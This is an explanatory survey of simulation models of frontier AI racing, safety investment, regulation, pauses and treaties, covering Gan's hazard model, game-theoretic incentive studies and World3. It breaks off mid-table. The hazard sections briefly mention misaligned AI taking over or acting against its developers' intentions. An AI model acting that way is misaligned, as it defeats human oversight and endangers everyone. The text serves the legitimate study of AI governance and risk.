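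Modellers can keep most of the benefit by using people or language models to discover possible moves, then writing the important ones into agents with explicit rules. For example, a modeller who sees a team secretly break a treaty can add that option to an agent-based model and run the model thousands of times with different chances of detection.

If a language model's choices matched those of human players in their averages, their variety and their responses to changed conditions, the model could reasonably replace those players in similar games. A modeller could use it to try out treaty terms before paying for sessions with people. But the match wouldn't establish that either the model or the players behave like the leaders of states or AI companies. Student players, for example, don't face elections, shareholders or the risk of dying in a war they start. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*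 (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, uses "Denmark" and "the United States" only as labels for prompts, and doesn't claim that the real countries would act the same way. A model would provide better evidence if it correctly predicted real decisions made after its training ended, since those decisions couldn't have been in its training data.

If institutions hand some of these decisions to AI, as Sahoo expects, it matters less whether the simulated decision-makers behave like people. A simulation could then use the same models and instructions as the institutions, and it would be more useful to compare its results with what those systems do in practice.

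## Representing safety work and the chance of catastrophe

In the three-lab example, safety was a level of effort, so a lab that cut its effort became more dangerous at once, regardless of what it had already learned. The safety threshold in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* advances over time, but at a fixed rate that no firm can change. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets labs build up a stock of safety knowledge and links that stock to a hazard rate. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the model to compare three racing labs with the same labs under a common rule. The numbers are illustrative rather than estimates, and the scenario they describe is partly based on a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

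### Three uses for computing power

A lab's computing power, K, doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab divides it among customers (share i), capability research (x) and safety research (s), so that i + x + s = 1. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Capability, F, goes from 0 to 1 over the takeoff period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^0.5

Here φ is research productivity, which rises tenfold over the takeoff period because better AI speeds up research. The exponent means a lab needs four times the computing power to progress twice as fast. At full speed the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and capability passes the halfway point only after about 15 months.

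Because a lab's computing power keeps growing, cutting the share it uses for research delays the lab relatively little. Halving that share from 50 to 25 percent extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 22. To extend it to 69 months, the lab has to cut the share to 0.06 percent. By the end of those 69 months, its computing power has grown about 2,900-fold, so 0.06 percent of it is more than the lab's entire supply at the start.

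### Safety knowledge as a stock

Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

dS/dt = 0.086 × [0.5 + 0.5 × (s/0.05)^0.5]

When 5 percent of computing power goes to safety, the bracket equals 1. Half of the learning at that level needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab also learns by studying the systems it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power, so raising the safety share fivefold, to 25 percent, speeds up learning by only 62 percent.

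Gan measures knowledge by the protection it gives. With S units of knowledge, every hazard is e^(−S) times what it would be with none. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds 1.03 units, which cuts all later hazards to 36 percent of what they would have been.

This equation rests on two optimistic assumptions, that knowledge gained on a weak system protects equally well against a much stronger one and that the supply of useful discoveries never runs out. It also rests on a pessimistic assumption, that learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety and not the amount. A lab with 64 times as much computing power therefore learns no faster if it devotes the same share.

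### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard rate, λ, combines two dangers:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

State hazard, h, is the danger of having a system of a given capability. It builds up every month, because the longer people use a system, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard, k, is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom. In the scenario, each accounts for half of the hazard at full speed.

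Adding up the hazard rate over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

This is the continuous version of multiplying together the chances of getting through each month. The scenario's 75 percent probability at full speed corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month by the end of the takeoff period. It can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. A full month at 1.20 would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months.

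### When delay lowers the risk and when it raises it

Slowing down has two opposite effects. Labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer at that level, exposed to its state hazard. For a short pause after which the lab continues exactly as before, Gan gives the reduction in cumulative hazard per month of pause as

v = mA − w

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the current state hazard.

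At the start of the takeoff period, the current system is fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead. Pausing for a month then reduces the danger by 0.086 × 1.39 = 0.119 through learning and adds only 0.002 through waiting. At month 17, a month's pause would reduce it by 0.057 but add 0.18. Pausing begins to add more danger than it removes at month 15.9, so a lab that pauses only after it sees clear signs of danger may be too late for the pause to help.

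A long takeoff is much safer in the scenario because nearly all the extra time comes early. On the 69-month path, capability is 0.06 after three years and reaches the halfway point in month 64. Labs then spend about 4.7 months in the more dangerous upper half, compared with 2.9 at full speed, but they enter it with enough extra knowledge to make hazards about 70 times smaller.

If safety research produces no knowledge, slowing down only prolongs exposure to the risk. Lowering the research share to 7.7 percent, which extends the takeoff period to 30 months, then raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. Gan proves that any constant cut in the research share raises the risk in this case, and also when safety research is only very slightly productive.

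A complete 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even when safety research is useless, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. The lab later moves through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it raises the risk. The benefit of the early pause depends on the assumption that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous, the accumulated computing power could make even the early pause raise the risk.

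The risk on the 69-month path also depends on how long safety research stays productive. The equations assume steady progress for almost six years, mostly on systems far weaker than the final one. If safety knowledge stopped growing after three years, the risk on this path would be about 30 percent instead of 6 percent.

### Why racing labs don't wait

In the race, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff period and keeps safety at 5 percent. Its expected payoff is

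e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

where H is the average of the three labs' cumulative hazards, because each contributes a third of the total. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the payoffs of all three. T is the lab's arrival date, r is a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, and B is what a surviving lab is worth without the prize. The prize for commercial leadership, Π, is three times B, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Arriving first helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

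A month's delay reduces a racing lab's payoff by 0.25 percent through discounting and by another 2.5 percent through worse odds of winning. It also makes the lab's own system safer, but that system accounts for only a third of the cumulative hazard. The lab therefore accepts the delay only if a month's delay by all three labs would reduce cumulative hazard by at least 3 × 0.0275 = 0.0825.

Gan's common rule sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their combined payoff. No lab's odds change when all three slow down together, and the labs get the full reduction in hazard. Another month of delay is then worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

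| Scenario | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The top row is an input, because Gan chose how strongly an early arrival affects the odds to make three racing labs pick 50 percent. The model therefore calculates what would follow if real labs raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

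The second row depends on how patient the labs are. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year instead of 3, the best common rule would shorten the takeoff period to 55 months and carry a 12 percent risk. The rule is also best only for the labs, since their combined payoff leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe. The third row may be more relevant to policy, because a rival outside the rule could limit how long its members are willing to wait. If the delay is limited to a year, more than half of the reduction in risk disappears.

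### The contest and the uncounted harm

Racing labs move faster than labs under a common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others (an externality). Gan removes each of these causes separately. The table gives the reduction in cumulative hazard that labs require to accept another month's delay, followed by the resulting chance of catastrophe.

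| | With the contest | Without the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.0825; 75% | 0.0075; 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 0.0275; 33% | 0.0025; 6% |

Removing both forces lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of the total reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it by 42 points, which leaves 27 points, or 39 percent, for the contest. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

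The order matters because the forces multiply. Counting only a third of the hazard triples the effect of every other reason to hurry, including the contest. The contest therefore has no fixed share of the danger, much as a rectangle's width has no fixed share of its area.

The best single force for a policymaker to remove is clearer, but it depends on how dangerous the race is. In the 75 percent scenario, ending the contest slows labs more than making them count all the harm they cause. When racing carries a 25 percent risk, the ranking reverses. Labs without the contest still devote 5.2 percent of computing power to capability research, compared with 3.1 percent for labs that count all the harm they cause.

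### Restraint, safety quotas and open publication

If one lab adopts the 0.06 percent research share on its own, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of it comes from the restrained lab's own system. If the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

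With three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times B, and by speeding up if it is worth less. In this scenario it is worth exactly three times B. The model also leaves out much of what restraint would mean in practice. The rivals finish in about month 20, but the restrained lab carries on for the next four years as if nobody else had AI that surpasses all human experts.

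A safety quota works better, but racing labs undo part of the benefit. If every lab had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety and kept its research share at 50 percent, the risk would fall to about 46 percent. But because extra safety makes speed less risky, the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule with the same quota, the risk is 4.1 percent. Gan uses this comparison to argue that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, won't slow the race.

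The labs in this example stop serving customers entirely, which doesn't lower their payoff because the payoff leaves out customer revenue. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably offset less of the quota.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies a single lab that can take extra computing power for safety from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow but exposes the lab to state hazard for longer. Using customers' computing power mostly early in the takeoff period lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, but customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during that period. Early use helps because the knowledge gained protects everything that comes after it. The lab has no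 rivals, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a race.

In Gan's model, open publication removes both forces. If every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about improving capability, none can get ahead, which ends the contest. Each lab's research also advances all the labs together, so the lab bears the full hazard its work adds, relative to what it gains from arriving sooner. The labs then choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, without anyone forcing them to. Publishing late or keeping some research private would restore part of the head start. The model leaves out foreign rivals who could use the findings.

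### What one hazard rate leaves out

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe: takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI, accumulating damage to society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. They argue that these rest on different assumptions, so doubts about one give little reason to dismiss the others. Gan's hazard rate mainly represents loss of control over misaligned AI. To use it for all five, a modeller has to assume that they respond to capability, time and safety knowledge in the same way.

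Advances in safety knowledge probably don't reduce the risk of misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse can begin with a system working as intended, and that a system doesn't need much autonomy to help someone cause severe harm. Research that makes AI more obedient might not help at all. Suppose misuse adds a constant hazard of 0.2 percent a month that safety knowledge can't reduce. The risk in the 18-month race barely changes, from 75 to 76 percent. Under the 69-month rule it triples from 6 to 18 percent, which is still much lower than in the race. Misuse also depends on who has access, so open publication could be far more dangerous than it is in Gan's model.

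Failures at different labs may also be correlated. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this could happen if important institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. Gan adds the three labs' hazards together, which treats them as independent. In this model, each lab at full speed has a 37 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of the three does so is 75 percent. If all three used the same flawed training method, so that either all of them failed or none did, the combined chance would be 37 percent.

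Correlation has the opposite effect on safeguards, making them more likely to fail together. Two safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time fail together 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but could do so up to 10 percent of the time if they share a weakness. A modeller therefore has to represent labs and safeguards separately to find out whether correlation makes the world safer or more dangerous.

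A catastrophe in Gan's model is always permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki treat prevention and recovery separately, because even a civilisation-scale disaster might not end humanity's prospects. A simple extension of Gan's model sends the world into a crisis first, from which it either recovers or collapses for good. If the monthly rates are 10 percent for recovery and 2 percent for permanent collapse, one crisis in six becomes permanent. If development resumes where it left off after each recovery, the risk of permanent collapse in the race falls from 75 to about 21 percent. The extension also makes it possible to represent the effect of stockpiles and backup systems, which have none in the original model.

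To represent slow erosion, a model needs a separate stock, like the stocks of resilience and human influence discussed earlier. The common rule might even speed up the erosion. With 0.06 percent of computing power going to capability research and 5 percent to safety, customers get almost 95 percent of a rapidly growing supply. Society would then have nearly six years of cheap, abundant AI in which to become dependent on it. Gan's state hazard depends on how capable AI is but not on how much people use it.

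Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, for example because AI that is still under control can help align its successors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that catastrophe could come long after the first AGI. At the end of the 18-month race, state hazard alone is about 0.60 a month, and the model then sets it to zero. If this hazard instead declined only as fast as safety knowledge grew, it would add about 6.9 to the cumulative hazard and make catastrophe almost certain. Under the common rule, the same change would raise the risk from 6 to 14 percent. Gan tests versions with continuing danger but rescales the hazards so that the total risk at full speed stays at 75 percent. In those versions, delay late in the takeoff period becomes more valuable because the knowledge it produces also reduces the danger in the years that follow.

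## Representing regulation, pauses and agreements

Gan's common rule binds all three labs from the first day, and nobody in the model has to pass it, enforce it or stop a country from leaving it. In practice, someone must notice a danger, turn it into a rule and find out whether developers obey. Each of these steps takes time and can fail, so a model of governance needs to include at least some of them.

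### From harm to regulation

In 2026, WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues at AI Safety Camp, a programme for AI safety research projects, built a system-dynamics model of how a pause might come about. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes its three layers. The bottom layer, reality, contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. It feeds into perception, which covers present and expected future harms. Perception feeds into response, where public concern, activism and industry influence shape national and international regulation. Regulation then limits development in the bottom layer.

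In one reinforcing loop, advances in capability provide better research tools and attract investment, which lead to further advances. The same advances help safety research but also make AI harder to control. The main balancing loop starts with harm and loss of control, which cause public grievance and eventually regulation. Activists help turn grievance into regulation faster, while companies with a stake in AI obstruct that process.

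Every variable runs from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means full AGI, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold. The common scale simplifies the equations, but nobody can observe a public grievance of 0.4, so a modeller would need a rule for converting opinion polls to that scale before comparing the model with data.

The model also replaces headline incidents with an average incident rate, so it has the weakness of averaged shocks described earlier. If major incidents happen at random, once every five years on average, 37 percent of five-year periods have none. Those periods could be the most dangerous, because the public may stay calm while capability grows without new rules.

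WillPetillo and colleagues mainly found that the path from harm to regulation has many steps, with some loss and delay at each. As an invented example, suppose harm must lead to public awareness, then concern, then political pressure, then law. If each of these four steps passes on 70 percent of the signal and takes six months, 24 percent of it arrives after two years. The team therefore thinks that transparency bills such as the AI Risk Evaluation Act could matter more than they appear to, if these bills speed up the response to future incidents.

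They consider it even more important to amplify the signal at some step. The public might overreact to an incident, or politicians might go further than voters ask. In the example, politicians would have to respond with about 2.9 times the pressure they received to offset the losses in the first three steps.

This finding mostly describes the path the team drew. They revised the model when its output seemed implausible to them, so its agreement with their intuitions isn't independent evidence. They also haven't yet done a sensitivity analysis. WillPetillo and colleagues say the model was mainly useful for making causal assumptions explicit and directing further research, and they treat its output mainly as a consistency check.

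### A limit that chases growth

The team also built a much smaller model in which a limit tries to catch up with something that feeds its own growth. They describe its behaviour in words, and the following equations reproduce that behaviour:

dC/dt = a (C − L)

dL/dt = k (C − L)

C is capacity and L is the limiter, which here represents regulation. Capacity grows at a times the gap between them, while the limiter grows at k times the gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − k.

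If k is smaller than a, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If they are equal, the gap stays constant and capacity grows linearly. If k is larger than a, the gap shrinks and capacity levels off after rising by a/(k − a) times the starting gap. With a = 0.5 and k = 0.7 per year and a starting gap of 1, capacity rises by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in total, and the gap halves about every three and a half years.

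WillPetillo and colleagues observe that the starting values change only the scale of the graph, not its shape. But the scale may be what matters for existential risk. If capacity starts at 0.2 on the team's scale, with no regulation, it levels off at 0.7 when k is 0.7 and at 1.2 when k is 0.6. The two curves have the same shape, but only the second passes full AGI.

The small model has no delay. To add one, let the limiter respond to the gap as it was τ years ago, with no response at all during the first τ years. This is an invented extension, and the values of a and k are illustrative too. The balance now holds only if τ is shorter than

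arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²)

which is 1.6 years for the values above. With a longer delay, the limiter is still reacting to an old, large gap after the real gap has closed. It overshoots, the gap becomes negative, and the swings grow larger each time. If perception instead trails gradually, as in the earlier equation for perceived danger, the longest workable delay is 1/a, or 2 years, however strong the response is.

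A negative gap has no clear meaning. In the equations, it makes capacity shrink, which would imply that strict rules make developers lose the ability to build AI. A modeller could instead assume that capacity never falls and stops growing when the limiter catches up. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Delay | Capacity can shrink | Capacity can't shrink |
|---|---|---|
| None | Levels off 2.5 above the start | Levels off 2.5 above the start |
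| 1 year | Overshoots slightly, then settles at 2.5 | Stops at 2.7 |
| 2 years | Swings ever more widely | Stops at 8.7, after about 7 years |
| 5 years | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially |

The two versions also have different implications for how strongly a slow regulator should respond. In the original version, doubling k to 1.4 reduces the longest workable delay from 1.6 years to 0.9, which seems to favour a weak response. In the second version, where capacity can't shrink, the same change makes growth stop sooner. With a two-year delay, capacity stops growing at 3.6 above its starting level instead of 8.7. The second version is more realistic for AI, so a modeller who relied on the first could recommend a weak response because of an error in the equations.

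### Sanctions and rewards between developers

The pause model has one regulator and one AI industry, whereas Han's race model can show how individual developers respond to incentives. In its short race, at the settings used earlier, if the probability of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent, developing safely is better for the developers as a group but doesn't spread among them.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, add developers who are always safe and who punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down from the next round onwards. They might report it to the authorities or refuse to collaborate with it. Punishing also slows down the punisher. If each loses an amount of speed x, punishers spread more easily than unsafe developers when the probability of disaster is above

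1 − 1/(s + 2W/r), where r = (W − x)/(s − x)

Here s is the speed of an unsafe developer, W is the number of development steps, and r is the number of rounds the race lasts. With s = 1.5 and W = 100, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Speed each loses | Punisher's speed | Unsafe developer's speed | Punishers spread above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 72% |
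| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.5 | No progress | 0 | 33% |

Punishment works here even when it hurts the punisher as much as the rival. In the third row, the unsafe developer still wins, but it takes 198 rounds instead of 67. The prize is therefore worth a third as much, because the model measures success by average payoff per round. In the last row, neither developer ever finishes, and punishers do better overall because they still win prizes when they race one another.

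This depends on developers racing in pairs. A third developer could overtake both while they held each other back. The punisher also always knows what its rival did in the previous round, which is a strong assumption for companies that keep their research secret.

Strong sanctions can also suppress unsafe conduct that is beneficial by the model's measure of welfare. Suppose punishment slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7 and the unsafe developer from 1.5 to 0.5, so the punisher wins. Safe conduct can then become common even when the probability of disaster is below 33 percent and the developers would earn more if they all took the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, but the label doesn't fit a risk of extinction because their measure of welfare leaves out the public.

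Rewards work differently. A rewarding developer is always safe and gives other safe developers extra speed g, at a cost x to its own. It spreads more easily than an unsafe developer when the probability of disaster is above

1 − (1 + g − x)/(3s)

With g = 3 and x = 1.5, the threshold falls from 78 to 44 percent. Rewarding developers never become common, because other safe developers accept their help without giving any. But rewarding developers can displace unsafe ones, and are then displaced by ordinary safe developers.

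Rewards don't cause over-regulation in this model, so Han and colleagues suggest using them when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. In the range where safety needs support, sanctions usually reduce unsafe conduct more than rewards do, unless rewards are large and take very little to provide relative to their effect. A safe developer in this model can't cause a disaster. If even careful development carried some risk, as it does in Gan's model, rewarding it with extra speed could bring disaster sooner.

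### Pledges with penalties

To choose between sanctions and rewards, a regulator needs to know how likely a disaster is. Han, Santos and colleagues point out in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that the data needed to estimate this usually don't exist early in a technology's development. They propose voluntary agreements as a way around the problem.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models voluntary safety agreements between AI developers. Before a race, two developers can each pledge to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both do. If a developer then breaks its pledge, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that never pledged can be unsafe without penalty.

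When the probability of disaster is low, developers that refuse to pledge and take risks become the most common type. In the middle range, the most common type acts safely with partners that have also pledged, acts unsafely with anyone else, and punishes partners that cheat. At high probabilities, most developers act safely without needing an agreement. In each range, the outcome is therefore close to what the developers would want as a group, even though no regulator has estimated the risk.

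In the main version, a developer that won't pledge can't exploit a rival that is willing to, because the rival stops being careful too. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which willing rivals stay careful whatever the other developer does. The safety outcomes were similar, and the mix of strategies changed slightly.

Weak punishment lets some developers pledge and then cheat. The study covers only two developers at a time and leaves larger agreements for future work. If an agreement needed the consent of five companies, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of consenting, all five would consent only 59 percent of the time. Letting developers stay out is also harder to defend for existential risk, because a developer that opts out can still endanger everyone else.

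### The White House accord

The US President and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It asks each company to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

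Gan represents the accord as extra safety effort and puts no limit on the speed of the race. If all three labs raise the share of computing power they give to safety from 5 to 10 percent, they also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 59 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. Even with a 25 percent safety share, the chance stays above 50 percent.

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising that share to 61 percent, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Under a common rule, the same improvement would lower it from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

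Turning the accord's four requirements into law would make them binding but still let each company set its own pace. According to Gan, a voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't help much, because each lab would gain by breaking it. A common rule on speed might also raise competition-law questions, since rivals would be agreeing on how much research to do.

The conclusion that the accord won't slow the race follows from how Gan represents the accord. In the model, labs know the hazard exactly, so they learn nothing from an audit. A real audit might reveal that an AI system is more dangerous than its developer thought, and the developer might then delay it. To include this effect, a modeller could give each lab a belief about the hazard and have audits make that belief more accurate. Audits would then slow labs that had been too optimistic, but might speed up labs that had been too cautious.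 An auditor with the power to block a training run would affect speed directly, but the accord has no penalties to enforce such a decision.

### Verification under time pressure

Once an agreement limits speed, each party has to worry that another will secretly break it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses restraint between two countries and argues that an agreement holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance. As that time shrinks, deterring a secret advance requires more monitoring, but neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. The agreement may therefore become unsustainable even while one country is ahead.

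An invented example shows how quickly the required chance of detection rises as AI research speeds up. Suppose a country must counter a secret advance within 12 months and needs 4 months to do so once it knows. Inspectors then have 8 months to find the advance, and for a 90 percent chance of success they need a 25 percent chance of detecting it each month. If faster AI research cuts the 12 months to 6, inspectors have only 2 months and need a 68 percent chance each month. If it cuts the 12 months to 4, they have no time left to find the advance.

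A faster response also lowers the required chance of detection. If the country needed only 2 months to react, the required monthly chance with a 6-month window would fall from 68 to 44 percent. A model that represents verification with one fixed probability of getting caught can't show either effect, because it leaves out the time remaining after detection.

Inspectors can also accuse a country that has done nothing wrong. If the chance of a false alarm is 2 percent each month, the chance of at least one within five years is 70 percent. More sensitive monitoring usually produces more false alarms, and each one might lead another country to leave the agreement. The model therefore needs separate variables for what a country has done and what the others believe it has done, plus a rule for how they respond to ambiguous evidence.

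Deterrence depends on the penalty as well as the chance of detection. Han and colleagues found that the risk of losing a round's income when caught doesn't change the results of a short race, because that income is tiny compared with the prize. To deter cheating in a short race, a penalty has to reduce the developer's speed or its chance of winning.

### Leaving a treaty and ending it

Most models of a pause assume that it ends on a set date or when AI becomes safe enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer. None specifies conditions that would end the treaty entirely. Their exit clauses mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

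A modeller can represent withdrawal by treating each country as inside the treaty, serving a notice period, or outside. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that obtains enough chips to match the leaders.

A short notice period helps members respond to outsiders but gives them less warning about each other. With the four-month notice period in the verification example, a country that takes four months to respond would be ready just as its rival's notice expired. If it took six months, the rival would have a two-month head start. Construction times may also change, so a simulation covering many years could tie the notice period to them.

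Finke distinguishes leaving a treaty from relaxing its limits. One option is a fixed time limit, after which members vote on an extension. A fixed limit is easy to verify, but developers who expect the treaty to lapse can prepare for a rush. In Gan's equations, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so after two years a lab has 16 times as many chips and can do research four times as fast at the same level of capability.

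Another option is to relax the limits when a council of experts judges that the danger has fallen far enough. Companies would then have a reason to satisfy the council's criteria whether or not their AI was any safer, and people who wanted to keep the treaty might try to prevent the council from reaching that judgement. A modeller can represent this with one stock for actual safety knowledge and another for the evidence the council sees. If developers can add to the evidence without adding to the knowledge, the treaty may end too early.

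Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This arrangement is hard to simulate because the modeller must specify rules that the negotiators deliberately left open. The modeller could run the simulation with several possible sets of conditions, or have people or language models play the organisation and choose them.

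A limit can also lose its effect even when everyone obeys it. Finke notes that under a cap on the computing power used to train an AI, better algorithms and data would still allow progress. In Kwa's equation for software progress, with diminishing returns of 0.5 and constant research output, efficiency rises 6.8-fold in two years. To keep effective compute constant, the cap would have to fall to about 15 percent of its original level over those two years. A modeller who treats a fixed cap as a complete pause will overstate its effect.

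### Who joins

Outsiders limit how much an agreement's members can slow down. Suppose the strongest outsider is 24 months behind. If the members stop completely, it catches up in 24 months, and if they continue at half speed, it catches up in 48. If the members stop completely but chips and researchers move to the outsider and make it 50 percent faster, it catches up in only 16 months. Finke puts the current American lead over China at around 7 months, so whether China joins has a large effect on how long a pause could last.

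How much each member adds to an agreement also depends on who else has joined. When one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's slow pace, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. When the other two join as well, it falls by another 51 points. A lab deciding whether to join therefore has to predict what the others will do, and the model has to specify how it does so. If every lab assumes that the rest will stay out, a worthwhile agreement may never form.

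Membership also changes during a run. One departure can make the agreement less valuable to the remaining members, leading others to leave in turn. An agent-based model can represent this chain, while a system-dynamics model that tracks only the share of developers covered by the treaty would not show which members left or who was monitoring them. These details matter most when one member has the largest lab or does most of the monitoring.

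### Industry influence and changing rules

The companies subject to a rule can also influence it. In the AI Safety Camp model, faster development makes the economy more dependent on AI. This dependence funds lobbying against a pause, which allows development to continue. Voluntary commitments can make binding rules seem unnecessary, and companies can satisfy public pressure by redefining safety as a set of minor problems. A major incident or scandal may interrupt the process.

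The small model of capacity and limits can show why this loop matters. Let the strength of the regulatory response fall as capacity grows:

k = 0.7/(1 + mc)

where c is the amount by which capacity has risen since the start and m is the strength of industry influence. The other values are as before, with no delay. If m is 0, capacity levels off 2.5 above the start, and if m is 0.05, it levels off at 3.4. But if m is 0.1, it never levels off. The gap narrows for about 18 years and then widens again. An observer in year 10 would see regulation steadily catching up and might conclude that it was working.

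The dividing line is at m = 0.07, and nobody knows how to measure m for the AI industry. The equation also assumes that influence always weakens the response. A large company might instead support strict rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, which could slow the industry while strengthening its leaders. A modeller would need to include separate companies with different interests in each rule to represent that.

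Governments change what a rule covers as well as how strict it is, and this may be the hardest feature to encode. A simulation can easily tighten a cap on computing power after an accident, but it can't switch to licensing developers or taxing chips unless the modeller has already included those options. A modeller can give simulated legislators a list of possible rules and a procedure for choosing among them, or let language models write new ones, as in Rehm's fishery. Either way, simulated developers should be able to respond to a rule before it takes effect, for example by moving a training run abroad or lobbying for a delay.

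## Fitting a model to the historical record

Most of the numbers in the models described so far are guesses or illustrations. Modellers would rather take them from history, and World3, the system-dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), shows how far that is possible. World3 covers population, industry and the environment rather than AI, but its builders had a similar problem because they had data on growth and none on the global collapse in which most of their scenarios ended. Researchers have since compared the model with half a century of data, the longest such test available.

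### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 simulates the world from 1900 to 2100 in five linked sectors: population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two reinforcing loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital produces more output to invest in further capital. Balancing loops get stronger as land and resources run short and pollution builds up.

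The industrial loop shows how growth can turn into decline. WorldDynamics, a software package that includes World3, lists the equations. Leaving out idle capacity, they amount to

O = K (1 − f)/v

dK/dt = iO − K/L

where K is industrial capital, O is yearly output, f is the share of capital tied up in extracting resources, v is the capital needed for each unit of yearly output, i is the share of output reinvested, and L is how long capital lasts. The usual value of v is 3. For L it is 14 years, according to Wolfram's *S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*, which documents a software version of the model.

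Suppose industry reinvests 40 percent of its output. While extraction uses 5 percent of capital, capital grows by 5.5 percent a year. As resources run out, the share used for extraction, f, rises. Growth stops when f reaches 46 percent, and capital shrinks beyond that point. Data from the years when f was small can confirm the growth rate, but they don't show how fast f will rise later.

*The Limits to Growth* presented 12 scenarios, and later comparisons concentrate on four. In "business as usual", which assumes nothing beyond historical averages, resource depletion causes a collapse. If the initial resources are doubled, pollution causes the collapse instead. Adding very rapid technological progress leads to a moderate decline because of the technology's rising cost. In the "stabilised world", people also choose smaller families and limit industrial output, and there is no collapse.

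### Four futures with nearly the same past

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, compared these four scenarios with data on ten variables, using the 2004 version of World3. A scenario could count as the closest fit on a variable only if its latest value was within about 20 percent of the data, its recent rate of change was within 50 percent, and its typical error over the whole period was within 20 percent. For most variables, the period began in 1990. The table shows how far the latest values were from the data for four of the variables.

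| | Business as usual | Doubled resources | Rapid technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
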